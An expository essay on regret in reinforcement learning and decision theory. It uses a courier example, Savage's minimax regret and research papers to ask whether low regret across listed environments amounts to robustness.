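# Regret over finite horizons, and whether low regret amounts to robustness

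## What regret measures and how it is computed

In decision theory and machine learning, an agent's regret is the total reward an optimal policy would have earned over a given period, minus the total the agent's own policy earned. In 1951, the statistician Leonard Savage proposed that people choose the action whose worst possible regret is smallest. Regret later became a standard measure of performance in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward.

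Low regret in many different environments seems to indicate robustness, because the agent did nearly as well as possible in each. Critics answer that regret covers only the environments somebody thought to list, and that it leaves out harm that even the best policy suffers. Judging between these views requires knowing exactly what regret measures, which is easier to get wrong than one would expect from its one-line definition.

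### Policy, environment and value

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), a book-length overview of the field, starts from an agent that acts in steps. At each step, the agent takes an action, and the environment determines the observation and numerical reward that follow. A policy is a rule that maps what the agent has observed so far to its next action, or to probabilities of actions. The horizon, written T, is the number of steps over which rewards count.

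The value of a policy in a given environment is its expected total reward over the horizon ("expected" because the policy and the environment may both involve chance). The optimal value is the highest value any policy could obtain in that environment, if someone who knew fully how the environment works had picked the policy. Regret is then

$$\text{Regret}_T(\pi, E) = V^*_T(E) - V^{\pi}_T(E)$$

where π is the policy the agent follows, E is the environment, and the two V's are the optimal value and the policy's own value.

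Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives this definition for almost any kind of environment, including those the agent only partly observes. He notes that it does not discount rewards, so a reward on the last step counts as much as one on the first. He also notes that regret is never negative. This is because the policy the agent follows is itself a candidate for best policy, so the best policy cannot do worse.

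### A courier with two routes

Each morning for 100 days, a courier chooses between a bridge and a road. The bridge pays 10 a day if it is open and 0 if it is closed. The road always pays 8. In environment E1 the bridge is always open, and in E2 it is always closed. The courier does not know which environment is real and can find out only by trying the bridge.

With full knowledge, the best policy in E1 takes the bridge every day and earns 1,000, and the best policy in E2 takes the road every day and earns 800. Here is how three policies compare with those totals.

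| Policy | Value in E1 | Regret in E1 | Value in E2 | Regret in E2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always the bridge | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 800 |
| B: always the road | 800 | 200 | 800 | 0 |
| C: the bridge until it fails to pay, then the road | 1,000 | 0 | 792 | 8 |

Policy B earns the same in both environments, but its regret is 200 in one and 0 in the other because the comparator (the policy it is measured against) changes with the environment. The most a courier can earn over the 100 days is 200 lower in E2, but this difference doesn't add to any policy's regret, because regret counts only avoidable loss.

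The comparator is chosen using the environment's probabilities, without knowledge of how each random draw will turn out. Suppose the bridge opens at random, with probability 0.9 each day, and the courier must choose a route before finding out whether it is open. Taking the bridge then earns 9 a day on average, so the optimal value is 900 and policy B has a regret of 100. If the bridge happened to be closed on 30 days out of 100, B would have earned 800 and the optimal policy 700. B's regret would still be 100, since the definition compares expectations. A clairvoyant who saw each day's draw in advance would expect to earn 980, but no policy can do that, so 980 is not the optimal value. Murphy mentions that people often call the comparator the "best policy in hindsight", which is a little misleading because the hindsight covers only the probabilities, not the draws.

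Under Murphy's definition, the comparator can also be the best policy within a chosen class, which matters if the class is narrow. For example, if the class contains only "always the road", B has zero regret everywhere. In the courier's table and in what follows, the comparator is the best of all policies.

### One long run or many short episodes

Authors who speak of regret "summed over time" usually mean one of two things.

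One-run regret is what the table shows. The agent starts once, acts for T steps, and its expected total comes off the optimal total. Episodic regret applies when the agent plays K episodes of H steps each and the environment goes back to a starting state every time. Zhang, Xue and Zheng (2026), in *Variance-Aware Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Bounds for Online Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left( V^*_1(s^k_1) - V^{\pi^k}_1(s^k_1) \right), \qquad T = KH$$

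where $s^k_1$ is the state in which episode k starts (they let an adversary pick it) and $\pi^k$ is the policy the agent uses in that episode. Each term is a gap between two values at the start of an episode, and there are K such terms.

With a single episode, the two definitions coincide. They also agree for B in E1 if we split the 100 days into ten episodes of ten days, since each episode has a gap of 20 and the total is 200. They agree here because nothing the courier does today affects what the routes pay tomorrow. In most problems, actions do have later effects, and the reset then matters a good deal because it limits the damage from a mistake to one episode. A courier who wrecks the van in episode 3 has it back for episode 4, whereas in a single run the damage can last until the end.

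The episodic formula also assigns one policy to each episode. If that policy depends only on the date, and the courier revises it only between episodes, starting with the bridge costs ten days' pay in E2, a regret of 80. Policy C has a regret of 8 because it can switch on the second morning.

Some problems fit neither definition. *No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2019) deals with tasks in which an episode ends only when the agent reaches a goal, and the agent incurs costs along the way. A policy that never reaches the goal has an infinite expected cost. Under the episodic formula, choosing such a policy once would make regret infinite, even if the agent soon switched to another. The paper therefore uses a hybrid definition, which adds up the costs the agent actually incurred and subtracts the optimal policy's starting value once for each episode.

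### Charging the loss to individual actions

Regret is a single difference of totals, so it does not show which actions caused it. We can find those actions with an exact identity, which requires two more quantities and the term "state", meaning everything about the present situation that matters for what comes next.

Let $V^*_t(s)$ be the best expected total from step t to the end, starting in state s. Let $Q^*_t(s,a)$ be the expected total if the agent takes action a now and acts optimally from then on. By definition,

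$$Q^*_t(s,a) = r_t(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[V^*_{t+1}(s')\right], \qquad V^*_t(s) = \max_a Q^*_t(s,a)$$

where r is the immediate reward and s′ the next state. These are the Bellman equations. The value that action a gives up is

$$\Delta_t(s,a) = V^*_t(s) - Q^*_t(s,a)$$

which Zhang and colleagues call the suboptimality gap. It is zero for a best action and positive for any other.

Now let the agent follow its own policy π, and add up the expected gaps along the way. At step t the expected gap is the expectation of $V^*_t(s_t) - r_t - V^*_{t+1}(s_{t+1})$. In the sum over all steps, every $V^*$ after the first appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, and these cancel. The term after the last step is zero because no reward is left to earn. What remains is $V^*_1(s_1)$ minus the expected sum of rewards, and that is the regret:

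$$\text{Regret}_T(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_t(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

This is a special case of the performance difference lemma. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin et al., 2026) states the lemma with an arbitrary expert in place of the optimal policy, and credits Howard (1960) and Kakade and Langford (2002). *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) proves it for episodes of length H by the same kind of cancellation. The derivation does not depend on how the policy picks its actions, so it covers policy C, whose choice depends on what it has already seen. If the environment itself depends on the whole past, the full history replaces the state; *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (2020) proves a version of the lemma for that case.

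The states in the sum are the ones the agent's own policy visits, but each gap includes every later consequence of the action. E1 would show this if it had an added rule that a courier who takes the road on day 1 loses the bridge permit for day 2. Taking the road on day 1 would then give up 4, 2 on each day. On day 2 the road would be the only option left, so taking it would give up nothing, and the whole loss of 4 would be counted on day 1. An evaluation of day 2 alone would find no fault, because the courier did the best thing possible in that situation. Comparing policies only on the states the agent reached is therefore different from computing regret.

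Grouping equal terms makes the sum easier to read. *Q-Learning with Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Regret* (2025) writes expected regret as the gap of each action times the number of times the agent takes it, added over all states, actions and steps. An earlier analysis, by Zhang, Zheng and Xue (2025), in *Regret-Optimal Q-Learning with Low Cost for Single-Agent and Federated Reinforcement Learning*, uses the same gaps. In the courier's case the products are short:

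- B in E1: a gap of 2, taken 100 times, makes 200.
- A in E2: a gap of 8, taken 100 times, makes 800.
- C in E2: a gap of 8, taken once, makes 8.

### A common slip

An easy mistake in computing regret is to take the best total still available from each day on, subtract what the policy will earn from that day on, and add up these differences over all the days.

For B in E1, the difference is 1,000 − 800 = 200 on day 1, 990 − 792 = 198 on day 2, and so on down to 2 on the last day. The sum is 200 + 198 + … + 2 = 10,100, but the courier could have earned at most 1,000 over the whole period, so the loss cannot be that large. The total is too high because it includes the same losses more than once. For example, the 2 that B gives up on day 50 is part of the difference on every day from day 1 to day 50, so it is counted fifty times.

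The correct sum subtracts $Q^*$, whereas the wrong one subtracts $V^\pi$. $Q^*$ assumes that the agent takes one action of its own and then acts optimally, so each loss is counted once. $V^\pi$ assumes that the agent keeps making the same mistakes, so each day's entry also includes all later losses. The error is easy to miss in testing because the two sums can agree when the losses come early. For C in E2, the wrong sum's entries are 8 on day 1 and 0 on every later day, so its total is correct.

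Some papers use this sum deliberately. Many study agents that act forever and discount a reward n steps ahead by a factor of γⁿ, for some γ below 1. *Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Short Burn-In Time* (2023) defines regret over T steps as the sum of $V^*(s_t) - V^{\pi_t}(s_t)$, the gap in remaining discounted value at every state the agent visits. This is a legitimate quantity, but it does not measure the total reward lost. With γ = 0.99, policy B in E1 has a gap of 2/(1 − 0.99) = 200 every day, so its regret over 100 days is 20,000.

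Even within that setting, definitions differ. The 2023 paper values each day's policy as if the agent would follow it for ever. *Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning with Multinomial Logistic Function Approximation* (2024) uses the value of what the agent will actually do, including later changes to its policy. The difference is large for policy C in E2, which takes the bridge on day 1. A courier who did that for ever would earn nothing, while the optimal discounted value is 8/(1 − 0.99) = 800, so the 2023 definition gives a regret of 800. The 2024 definition includes the switch to the road on day 2 and gives 8. The 2023 paper notes that no formal conversion exists between the two versions, but says the one that allows for later changes should be smaller because the agent's policy improves with time. A regret figure is therefore hard to interpret without its definition, and figures from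 two papers are even harder to compare.

### From a table to a single number

The courier's table lists two regrets for each policy. Ranking the policies, or calling one of them good, requires combining the two, and there are several ways to do that.

| Policy | Average regret, E1 and E2 equally likely | Worst-case regret | Larger regret over T days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 800 | 8T (in E2) |
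| B | 100 | 200 | 2T (in E1) |
| C | 4 | 8 | 8 (in E2) |

**Average regret** weights the regret in each environment by that environment's probability. *Information-directed sampling for bandits* (2025) computes it for an agent that holds a belief about which environment is the real one. It averages the optimal values in the environments, weighted by that belief, and subtracts the value of the agent's policy. If p is the probability of E1, then A has an average regret of 800(1 − p), B of 200p and C of 8(1 − p). B has lower average regret than C only if p is below about 4%, which means the courier is nearly sure that the bridge is closed.

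Average regret and average value rank policies identically. The averaged optimal value (900 when the two environments are equally likely) is the same whichever policy the courier follows, so the policy with the lowest average regret always has the highest average value. Regret does add a zero point, but the courier cannot always reach it. At equal odds, no policy has an average regret below 4, because finding out about the bridge loses 8 in E2 and never finding out loses far more in E1. Even a perfectly rational courier has this regret, because it starts out not knowing which environment it is in.

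**Worst-case regret** is the largest regret a policy has in any environment of the set. Computing it requires no probabilities. **Minimax regret** is the rule of choosing the policy whose worst-case regret is smallest, which is C among the three policies. No deterministic policy can do better, because E1 and E2 look the same until the courier first tries the bridge. A policy either tries the bridge on some day, which adds 8 to its regret in E2, or never tries it, which adds 200 to its regret in E1.

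A courier can improve on this slightly by choosing at random at the outset, following C with probability 25/26 and B with probability 1/26. The expected regret is then about 7.7 in both environments. It is debatable whether minimax regret is the right rule for an agent that must cope with uncertainty, and this arithmetic does not settle the question.

Cumulative regret is **sublinear** if it grows more slowly than the horizon, so that regret per step tends to zero. If the courier's job lasts T days instead of 100, A's regret in E2 is 8T and B's in E1 is 2T, so their regret per day stays at 8 and 2. C's total regret in E2 is 8 however long the job lasts, which is 0.08 a day over 100 days and 0.008 a day over 1,000. The regret at T = 100 alone cannot establish sublinearity, which depends on how regret grows as T increases.

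Most theorems about regret describe how it grows with the number of steps, T. Rewards and transitions are usually noisy, so one try is seldom enough to learn from, as it was with the bridge. For episodic problems with finitely many states and actions, Zhang and colleagues cite a worst-case lower bound proportional to √T, with a factor that rises with the number of states, the number of actions and the length of the episode. Several algorithms come close to this bound. When regret grows in proportion to √T, a run a hundred times as long has ten times the total regret and a tenth of the regret per step.

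Regret can grow more slowly still, roughly like the logarithm of T, when every wrong action is worse than the right one by some minimum gap. The bound in *Q-Learning with Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Regret* has this form, and its main terms are inversely proportional to the gaps. A smaller gap raises the bound, even though each mistake loses less reward, because the actions are harder to tell apart. Distinguishing two noisy actions whose average payoffs differ by Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² tries, and each try of the worse action adds Δ to the regret, so the total is on the order of 1/Δ.

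Leike calls a class of problems learnable if some algorithm is guaranteed to have sublinear regret on it. By that standard, reinforcement learning in fully general environments is not learnable, because an agent can fall into a situation it never recovers from.

Some papers measure regret against a different comparator. *Online Policy Optimization for Robust MDP* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2022) studies an agent whose environment may be any member of a given set, and defines a policy's value as its value in the worst member. Its regret formula is almost the same as the episodic one above, but the V's are worst-case values. On the courier's set the best worst-case value is 800, which B attains. B's regret in this sense is therefore zero and C's is 8, and the 200 that B forgoes when the bridge is open is not counted. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) also measures regret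 against a worst-case guarantee of this kind. A claim of "low regret" in a robust setting can thus mean that the agent comes close to the best guarantee, or that it comes close to the best policy for its actual environment.

Researchers already use different versions of regret to reason about robustness. The thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes deliberately generating situations in which an agent performs poorly, commonly using the agent's regret to measure how adverse a task is. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) assumes low average regret over families of prediction tasks and derives what an agent's internal memory must then contain. Policy C would do well by either measure, since its average regret is 4 and its worst is 8 in a job where the best possible total is 800 or 1,000. What can we infer about an agent's robustness from regret that low?

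## The case that low regret across a set of environments is robustness

The view that low regret is robustness starts from the fact that regret measures only avoidable loss. Some environments are bad for every agent, and a poor result is no evidence against an agent when no agent could have done better.

### Savage's argument

Savage proposed minimax regret in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951) and gave a fuller account in *Foundations of Statistics* (1972). In the later book he called the quantity "loss", because he found "regret" too emotional and thought it wrongly suggested that people always find out what they lost.

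One of his examples is a guessing game with three numbered coins, which are either two pennies and a dime or two dimes and a penny. The player must guess whether the odd coin is a penny or a dime. A wrong guess costs 8, and the player may pay 1 to look at one coin before guessing. The player also pays a tax of 10 if the odd coin is a penny and receives a bonus of 20 if it is a dime.

Nothing the player does changes the tax or the bonus, so neither affects regret. If the player doesn't look, the safest method is to guess by tossing a fair coin, which has an expected regret of 4 in every case. A player who looks at one of the three coins at random and guesses the opposite denomination is wrong one time in three, so the expected regret is 1 + 8/3, or about 3.67. This is the minimax-regret policy, and Savage thought every practising statistician would recommend it.

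Now suppose the player tries to maximize the worst possible income. The worst case is a penny, because of the tax, and the highest income possible there is −10. The player can guarantee this only by guessing "penny" every time without looking. The tax leads the player to this strategy even though no guess can change the tax. If the odd coin is a dime, this player loses 8 on the guess but still ends up with 12.

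Savage also objected that judging by worst income can make evidence useless. Suppose someone suspects that a ladder is defective. Replacing it loses 1. Using it gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 if it is defective. Replacing the ladder has the better worst income, and no test that might pass a defective ladder can change that. If choices are judged by regret instead, a test can change the decision. Replacing the ladder has a regret of 2 if it was sound, and using it has a regret of 9 if it was defective. Following a free test that is wrong 10% of the time has an expected regret of 0.2 if the ladder is sound and 0.9 if it is defective, so its worst case is better than that of always replacing the ladder or always using it.

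Parmigiani (1992), in *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism*, disputes that regret is immune to this kind of pessimism, giving an example where minimax regret suffers from it and the rule based on income does not. Regret therefore often has the advantage shown by the ladder, but not in every problem.

Savage did not think minimax regret was always right. He imagined an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Minimax regret requires tossing a coin to decide whether to take it, although he expected his readers to see betting against obsolescence as a very sound investment. He found the rule acceptable when the worst-case regret is quite small compared with what other serious options could lose. If a friend then recommends something else on a broker's tip, a person following the rule can reply that their own choice cannot lose more than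 this small amount, a guarantee the friend cannot give for the alternative.

Savage thought such problems were common because gathering information often risks little compared with what is at stake. The courier, for example, risks only 8 by trying the bridge once. So for Savage, the worst-case regret has to be low, not just the lowest available.

### Planning without probabilities

*Robustness & Deep Uncertainty* (Doss-Gollin, 2026), a set of lecture notes on climate risk, describes "deep uncertainty" as a situation in which experts disagree even about which outcomes are possible, as with sea-level rise by 2150. Choosing the plan with the highest expected benefit requires a probability for each scenario. Drawing on Lempert and Schlesinger (2000), Doss-Gollin argues that if nobody can defend those probabilities, whoever picks them in effect picks the plan.

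Worst-case regret requires only a list of scenarios and the payoff of each plan in each scenario. Planners call it opportunity-cost regret, to distinguish it from a measure that compares a plan's payoff in one scenario with its average payoff. Doss-Gollin gives the example of choosing between three dikes. The table shows the net benefit of each dike in millions of dollars, with the regret in brackets.

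| Dike | Low sea-level rise | Medium rise | High rise | Worst-case regret | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 (0) | 2 (2) | −6 (14) | 14 | 5.3 |
| Medium | 3 (6) | 4 (0) | 1 (7) | 7 | 4.3 |
| High | −2 (11) | 3 (1) | 8 (0) | 11 | 4.0 |

The best payoffs in the three scenarios are 9, 4 and 8. The medium dike has the smallest worst-case regret. The high dike has the smallest average regret, but only because the average weights the three scenarios equally, which assumes they are equally likely.

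A small worst-case regret is useful to someone without probabilities for a reason that takes one line to prove. Suppose a policy π has a regret of at most ε in every environment of a set. Then for any probabilities p over that set,

$$\sum_E p(E)\,V^{\pi}(E) \;\ge\; \sum_E p(E)\,V^*(E) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; \max_{\pi'} \sum_E p(E)\,V^{\pi'}(E) - \varepsilon$$

The left side is the policy's expected value under those probabilities. The first inequality holds because the policy is within ε of optimal in each environment. The second holds because no single policy can do better on average than using the best policy in each environment. The policy is therefore within ε of the best choice for someone who knows the right probabilities, whatever they are. In the dike example, the medium dike can fall short of that choice by at most 7, the high dike by at most 11, and the low dike by at most 14.

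This is close to what engineers mean by robustness. Doss-Gollin quotes Matalas and Fiering (1977), who call a design robust if errors in the estimates behind it make little difference to it. The inequality gives a version of this for errors in probabilities, whose effect is at most ε.

The best dike for each scenario assumes a planner who foresees the sea level, which may make the comparison unfair. *Risk-averse regret minimization in multi-stage stochastic programs* (Poursoltani, Delage and Georghiou, 2021) compares benchmarks with and without such foresight. It proves that both lead to the same decision if the planner minimises average regret, and also if the planner minimises worst-case regret, provided a technical condition holds. The decisions can differ if the planner's attitude to risk lies between these two. In the paper's example of a manager choosing among three projects, one such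 attitude leads to project C with the foresighted benchmark and project A with the other.

Electricity planners also use it. The *ISP Methodology* (2025) of AEMO, Australia's energy market operator, includes a ranking of candidate grid plans by "least-worst weighted regrets", and AEMO's *Consultation timeline* lists the method for use in the 2026 plan. Weighting the regrets makes the method a compromise between a pure worst case and an average.

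### When minimax regret guarantees success

A policy that scores within a few points of optimal can still fail if those points separate success from failure. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) proves that minimax regret avoids this problem under certain conditions.

Their subject is training agents in environments that a program designs. A developer supplies an environment with some features left open, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, and the program fills them in. According to Dennis (2023), in *On Problem Specification and Self-Referential Claims*, the developer can train for low worst-case regret and aim for a system that is robust to a complicated feature of the real problem, instead of specifying that feature or a probability distribution for it.

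The 2020 paper's method, PAIRED, trains three programs together. One builds mazes, and two agents try to solve them. The builder's reward is the score of one agent, the antagonist, minus the score of the other, the protagonist, which is the agent the developer wants to train. This reward favors mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot. An impossible maze gives the builder no reward because both agents fail, whereas a builder rewarded only for the protagonist's low scores could put the goal behind a solid wall. Dennis and colleagues prove that if training reaches an equilibrium in which the builder and the antagonist are jointly doing their best against the protagonist, the protagonist's policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret, though training may not reach one.

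The success guarantee concerns the minimax-regret policy itself, however someone finds it. It assumes that every achievable reward counts either as a success, between $S_{min}$ and $S_{max}$, or as a failure, between $F_{min}$ and $F_{max}$, and that every success pays more than every failure. The gap between the two classes must be wider than the spread within either:

$$S_{max} - S_{min} < S_{min} - F_{max}, \qquad F_{max} - F_{min} < S_{min} - F_{max}$$

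Finally, some policy must succeed in every environment where success is possible. The minimax-regret policy then also succeeds in all of those environments.

The proof compares every policy's regret with the gap, $C = S_{min} - F_{max}$. A policy that succeeds wherever success is possible has worst-case regret below C. In a solvable environment, it and the optimal policy both succeed, so its regret is at most the spread among successes. In an unsolvable environment, both fail, so its regret is at most the spread among failures. Both spreads are smaller than C. A policy that fails in any solvable environment earns at most $F_{max}$ where at least $S_{min}$ was available, so its regret there is at least C, and it cannot have the smallest worst-case regret.

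Without the condition on successes, minimax regret can select a policy that fails in one environment over a policy that succeeds in all of them. Suppose a success scores between 60 and 100 and a failure scores 50, so the worst success is only 10 better than a failure. A careful policy scores 60 in each of two environments, while a specialist scores 100 in one and fails in the other. If these are the only policies, the careful one has a worst-case regret of 40 and the specialist has one of 10, so minimax regret selects the specialist.

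The condition on failures matters for a similar reason. Suppose every success has a return of 60 and failures have returns between 0 and 50. In the one solvable environment, the careful policy succeeds and gets 60, while the specialist fails and gets 50. In an unsolvable environment, the careful policy gets 0 and the specialist gets 50. The careful policy's worst-case regret is therefore 50 and the specialist's is 10, so minimax regret again selects the specialist, even though it fails where success is possible.

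Dennis and colleagues also show that maximising average reward gives no such guarantee, whatever probabilities are assigned to the environments. In their example, a safe policy succeeds in all five environments, earning 75 in each. Each of five other policies earns 100 in four environments but fails in the remaining one, earning 0, and each fails in a different environment. Under any probabilities, the expected rewards of these five policies average 80, so at least one of them beats the safe policy. Minimising worst-case regret selects the safe policy, because its worst-case regret is 25 and that of each other policy is 100.

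This holds only if the agent cannot randomise. An agent that picks one of the five risky policies at random earns 80 on average in every environment, so its regret is 20, lower than the safe policy's 25. But it fails one time in five, while the safe policy never fails. The theorem's conditions do not exclude this case, because an expected reward of 80 counts as success. Chance in the environment can have the same effect. The guarantee is therefore reliable when each policy is certain to succeed or certain to fail in each environment, and weaker otherwise.

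### Regret after a change as a definition

Some researchers define robustness as low regret. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, study agents whose environment changes after training. They count an agent as having adapted to a change if its policy afterwards satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U] - \delta$$

where σ is the change, U is the agent's reward, $\pi_\sigma$ is the agent's policy after the change and $\pi^*_\sigma$ is the best policy after the change. The agent makes a single decision, so regret does not accumulate over time.

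The changes are interventions on the variables that make up the environment. Richens and Everitt focus on "local" interventions, which change one variable without reference to the others, for example by fixing its value, shifting it by a constant, or swapping true and false. They also allow random mixtures of these.

Suppose the courier's bridge is open on half of all days and a sign at the depot always shows correctly whether it is open. Following the sign earns an average of 9 a day. If somebody reverses the sign, a courier who still follows it takes the road when the bridge is open and the bridge when it is closed, and earns an average of 4. The best policy is now to read the sign backwards, which still earns 9, so a courier who keeps following the sign has a regret of 5 a day and one who switches has none.

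Measuring the drop in earnings would give the same answer here as measuring regret, but the two differ when the change lowers the best possible earnings. If the bridge closes for good, the most the courier can earn falls from 9 to 8. An agent that then earns 8 has adapted perfectly and has no regret, even though its earnings have dropped by 1.

The definition is more demanding when δ is smaller. A courier who always takes the road and never looks at the sign has a regret of at most 2 under any local change to the bridge or the sign. With δ = 2, that courier would count as robust without adapting at all. Small values of δ exclude such cases, and Richens and Everitt derive strong conclusions for small δ about what the agent must have learned.

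They acknowledge that their definition has limits. The inequality applies to the policy the agent has after adapting, so it leaves out any loss the agent incurs while discovering that a change has occurred. Their theorems exclude changes to the reward function. The theorems also exclude tasks in which the agent's action affects the reward through the environment, which rules out most sequential problems. They do not assume that interventions cover every change an agent might meet. Shifts that add new variables, for instance, are not naturally described as interventions.

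### Bounds that hold for every sequence of payoffs

So far the set of environments has been fairly small or has had a special structure. In online learning, the study of repeated decisions with feedback after each one, some regret bounds hold for every possible sequence of payoffs. Dennis and colleagues trace this literature back to Savage through work on sequential decisions.

Suppose an agent chooses among N actions on each of T days, every payoff lies between 0 and 1, and the agent learns the payoffs of all N actions each evening. It starts by giving every action a weight of 1. Each morning it picks an action at random, with probability proportional to the action's weight. Each evening it multiplies the weight of each action by $e^{\eta g}$, where g is that action's payoff that day and η is a small positive number.

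Let G be the agent's expected total and $G_i$ the total that action i would have earned if the agent had taken it every day. The sum of the weights starts at N. By a standard inequality (Hoeffding's lemma), each day multiplies the sum by at most $e^{\eta m + \eta^2/8}$, where m is the agent's expected payoff that day. After T days, the sum is therefore at most $N e^{\eta G + \eta^2 T/8}$. It is also at least $e^{\eta G_i}$, because that is the final weight of action i alone. Taking logarithms gives

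$$G_i - G \;\le\; \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}$$

and choosing $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N / T}$ makes the right side equal to $\sqrt{(T \ln N)/2}$.

No step assumes anything about where the payoffs come from. They may follow a trend, change abruptly, or come from an opponent who knows the agent's method and has fixed the whole sequence in advance. Only the agent's choices are random.

If such an opponent decides on which of the 100 days the bridge is open, policy C becomes fragile. When the bridge is closed only on day 1, C switches to the road for good and earns 792, while taking the bridge every day would have earned 990. The weighting method, rescaled to payoffs between 0 and 10, has a regret of at most 59 against the better of the two routes, whichever days the opponent picks. Over 10,000 days the bound is 589, or about 0.06 a day.

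This is the strongest reply to the complaint that regret covers only the environments somebody listed, because the set here contains every sequence of payoffs in the allowed range. However, the actions must be known, the payoffs must have a known range, and today's choice must not affect tomorrow's payoffs. The comparator is also the best single action taken every day, which is weaker than the optimal policy used in the rest of the courier's story. An agent that could foresee the closures and switch routes might earn much more.

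### Keeping several policies ready

Often no single policy can have low regret across a large set of environments. In *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026) propose preparing several policies in advance and choosing among them after deployment. They assume that the probabilities governing the environment are fixed but unknown, and lie in a given set. They prefer regret to worst-case value for Savage's reason: a low worst-case value may only reflect an environment that is hard for every policy.

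They define the regret of a portfolio Π as

$$\text{Rreg}(\Pi) = \sup_{u} \left( V^*_u - \max_{\pi \in \Pi} V^{\pi}_u \right)$$

where u ranges over the possible environments. For each environment, the formula takes the best policy in the portfolio and measures how far it falls short of the optimum. The portfolio's regret is the largest such shortfall.

Their introductory example is an actuator, a device that moves part of a machine, with an unknown amount of slip p between 0 and 1. The controller can set its calibration c to any multiple of 1/8 from 0 to 1, and succeeds with probability $1 - (p - c)^2$. The best single calibration is 1/2, with a worst-case regret of 1/4. A portfolio of 0, 1/2 and 1 reduces this to 1/16, and a portfolio of five evenly spaced calibrations reduces it to 1/64.

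Engelen and colleagues also tested portfolios on simulated drone flights in uncertain wind and on the climate control of a data centre. They divided the range of possible environments into 100 cells and computed an optimal policy for the middle of each. They then grouped the policies by their pattern of regret across all the cells and kept one from each group. In the data centre, where the highest possible value is 2,080, worst-case regret fell from 14.28 with one policy to 3.86 with two and 0.80 with ten. In the largest drone problem, where the highest possible value is 100, it fell from 0.126 with one policy to 0.017 with two and 0.003 with ten.

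Most of the gain came from the second policy, although in these problems a single policy's regret was already below 1% of the highest possible value. Each test used 1,000 randomly drawn environments, so the true worst-case regret may be somewhat higher. Finding it exactly is hard in general. Engelen and colleagues prove that even checking whether a given policy meets a regret target is coNP-hard, so no efficient method works for all cases unless P = NP. A claim of low worst-case regret over a rich set of environments can therefore be precise but hard to verify.

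Portfolio regret also assumes that somebody has already picked the best member. For the courier, a portfolio of "always the bridge" and "always the road" has zero regret in both E1 and E2, but the courier still has to find out which to use. Policy C finds this out but loses 8 in doing so. More generally, if an agent performs a task M times in the same environment, its total regret is at most M times the portfolio's regret, plus whatever it loses by using members other than the best one.

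Engelen and colleagues separately measured how well a selector finds the best policy in a portfolio. Their selector repeatedly tries the policy whose payoff could still plausibly be the highest. With ten policies in the data-centre portfolio, it had identified the best one in only about half of the runs after 10,000 trials. But the policy it recommended was nearly as good as the best, so by then the mistakes made little difference. A larger portfolio covers the set of environments better, but finding the best policy in it takes longer.

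### Robustness over a stated set

Defenders of this view can name the set of environments, the horizon, the comparator and the agent's largest regret, and claim only that the agent is robust to that degree over that set. Others can then check the claim, or dispute it by pointing to an environment in the set where the agent has higher regret.

Choosing the set still involves judgement. Doss-Gollin warns that measures of robustness often contain hidden probabilities. In his example, a dike meets its target in 70% of scenarios spread evenly between 0 and 2 metres of sea-level rise, but in 90% of scenarios concentrated between 0.3 and 0.7 metres. Worst-case regret avoids part of this problem, because listing many similar scenarios does not change a maximum. But leaving out a single scenario can still change the decision. If the planners in the dike example had left out the high rise, the low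 dike would have had a worst-case regret of only 2, against 6 for the medium dike and 11 for the high one. They would have built the low dike, and their claim about the two remaining scenarios would have been correct. If the sea had then risen to the high level, the low dike's net benefit would have been −6 and its regret 14.

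## The case that robustness concerns what the set leaves out

The planners who left the high rise in water level off their list chose a dike with low regret in every scenario they had considered. Critics of regret argue that designers always leave something out, and that people who ask for a robust agent mostly want one that copes when something left out happens. Regret over a list cannot measure this, because policies with the same regret in every listed environment can perform very differently in others.

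### A fourth policy and a third environment

Suppose the courier has another option, policy D, which takes the bridge on day 1. If the bridge pays that day, D takes it on every remaining day; otherwise, D takes the road on every remaining day.

Suppose also that in an environment E3, the bridge is open for 50 days and closes permanently on day 51. The best policy in E3 takes the bridge for the first 50 days and the road for the other 50, earning 900.

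| Policy | Regret in E1 | Regret in E2 | Value in E3 | Regret in E3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always the bridge | 0 | 800 | 500 | 400 |
| B: always the road | 200 | 0 | 800 | 100 |
| C: the bridge until it fails to pay, then the road | 0 | 8 | 892 | 8 |
| D: the bridge once, then commit | 0 | 8 | 500 | 400 |

In E3, C finds the bridge closed on day 51, loses 8 and switches to the road. D goes to the closed bridge on each of the last 50 days.

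In E1 and E2, C and D take the same route every day, so no statistic computed from their behavior there can separate them. Worst-case regret over E1 and E2 can also rank policies in the wrong order. B's is 25 times D's, yet B earns 300 more than D in E3.

### Policies that only look up answers

A policy can even have low regret on a list without containing any general rule. For example, a courier could follow a printed table in which each row gives a record of the payments so far and the route to take next. Reproducing C's behavior in E1 and E2 takes 199 rows, one for the first morning and 99 for the later mornings in each environment. For any record not in the table, the courier follows a default instruction.

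In E3, the table works until day 51, when the bridge route fails after 50 successes. No row matches that record, so the courier follows the default from day 52. Regret in E3 is 8 if the default is "road" and 400 if it is "bridge". The courier never uses the default in E1 or E2, so regret there is the same in both cases.

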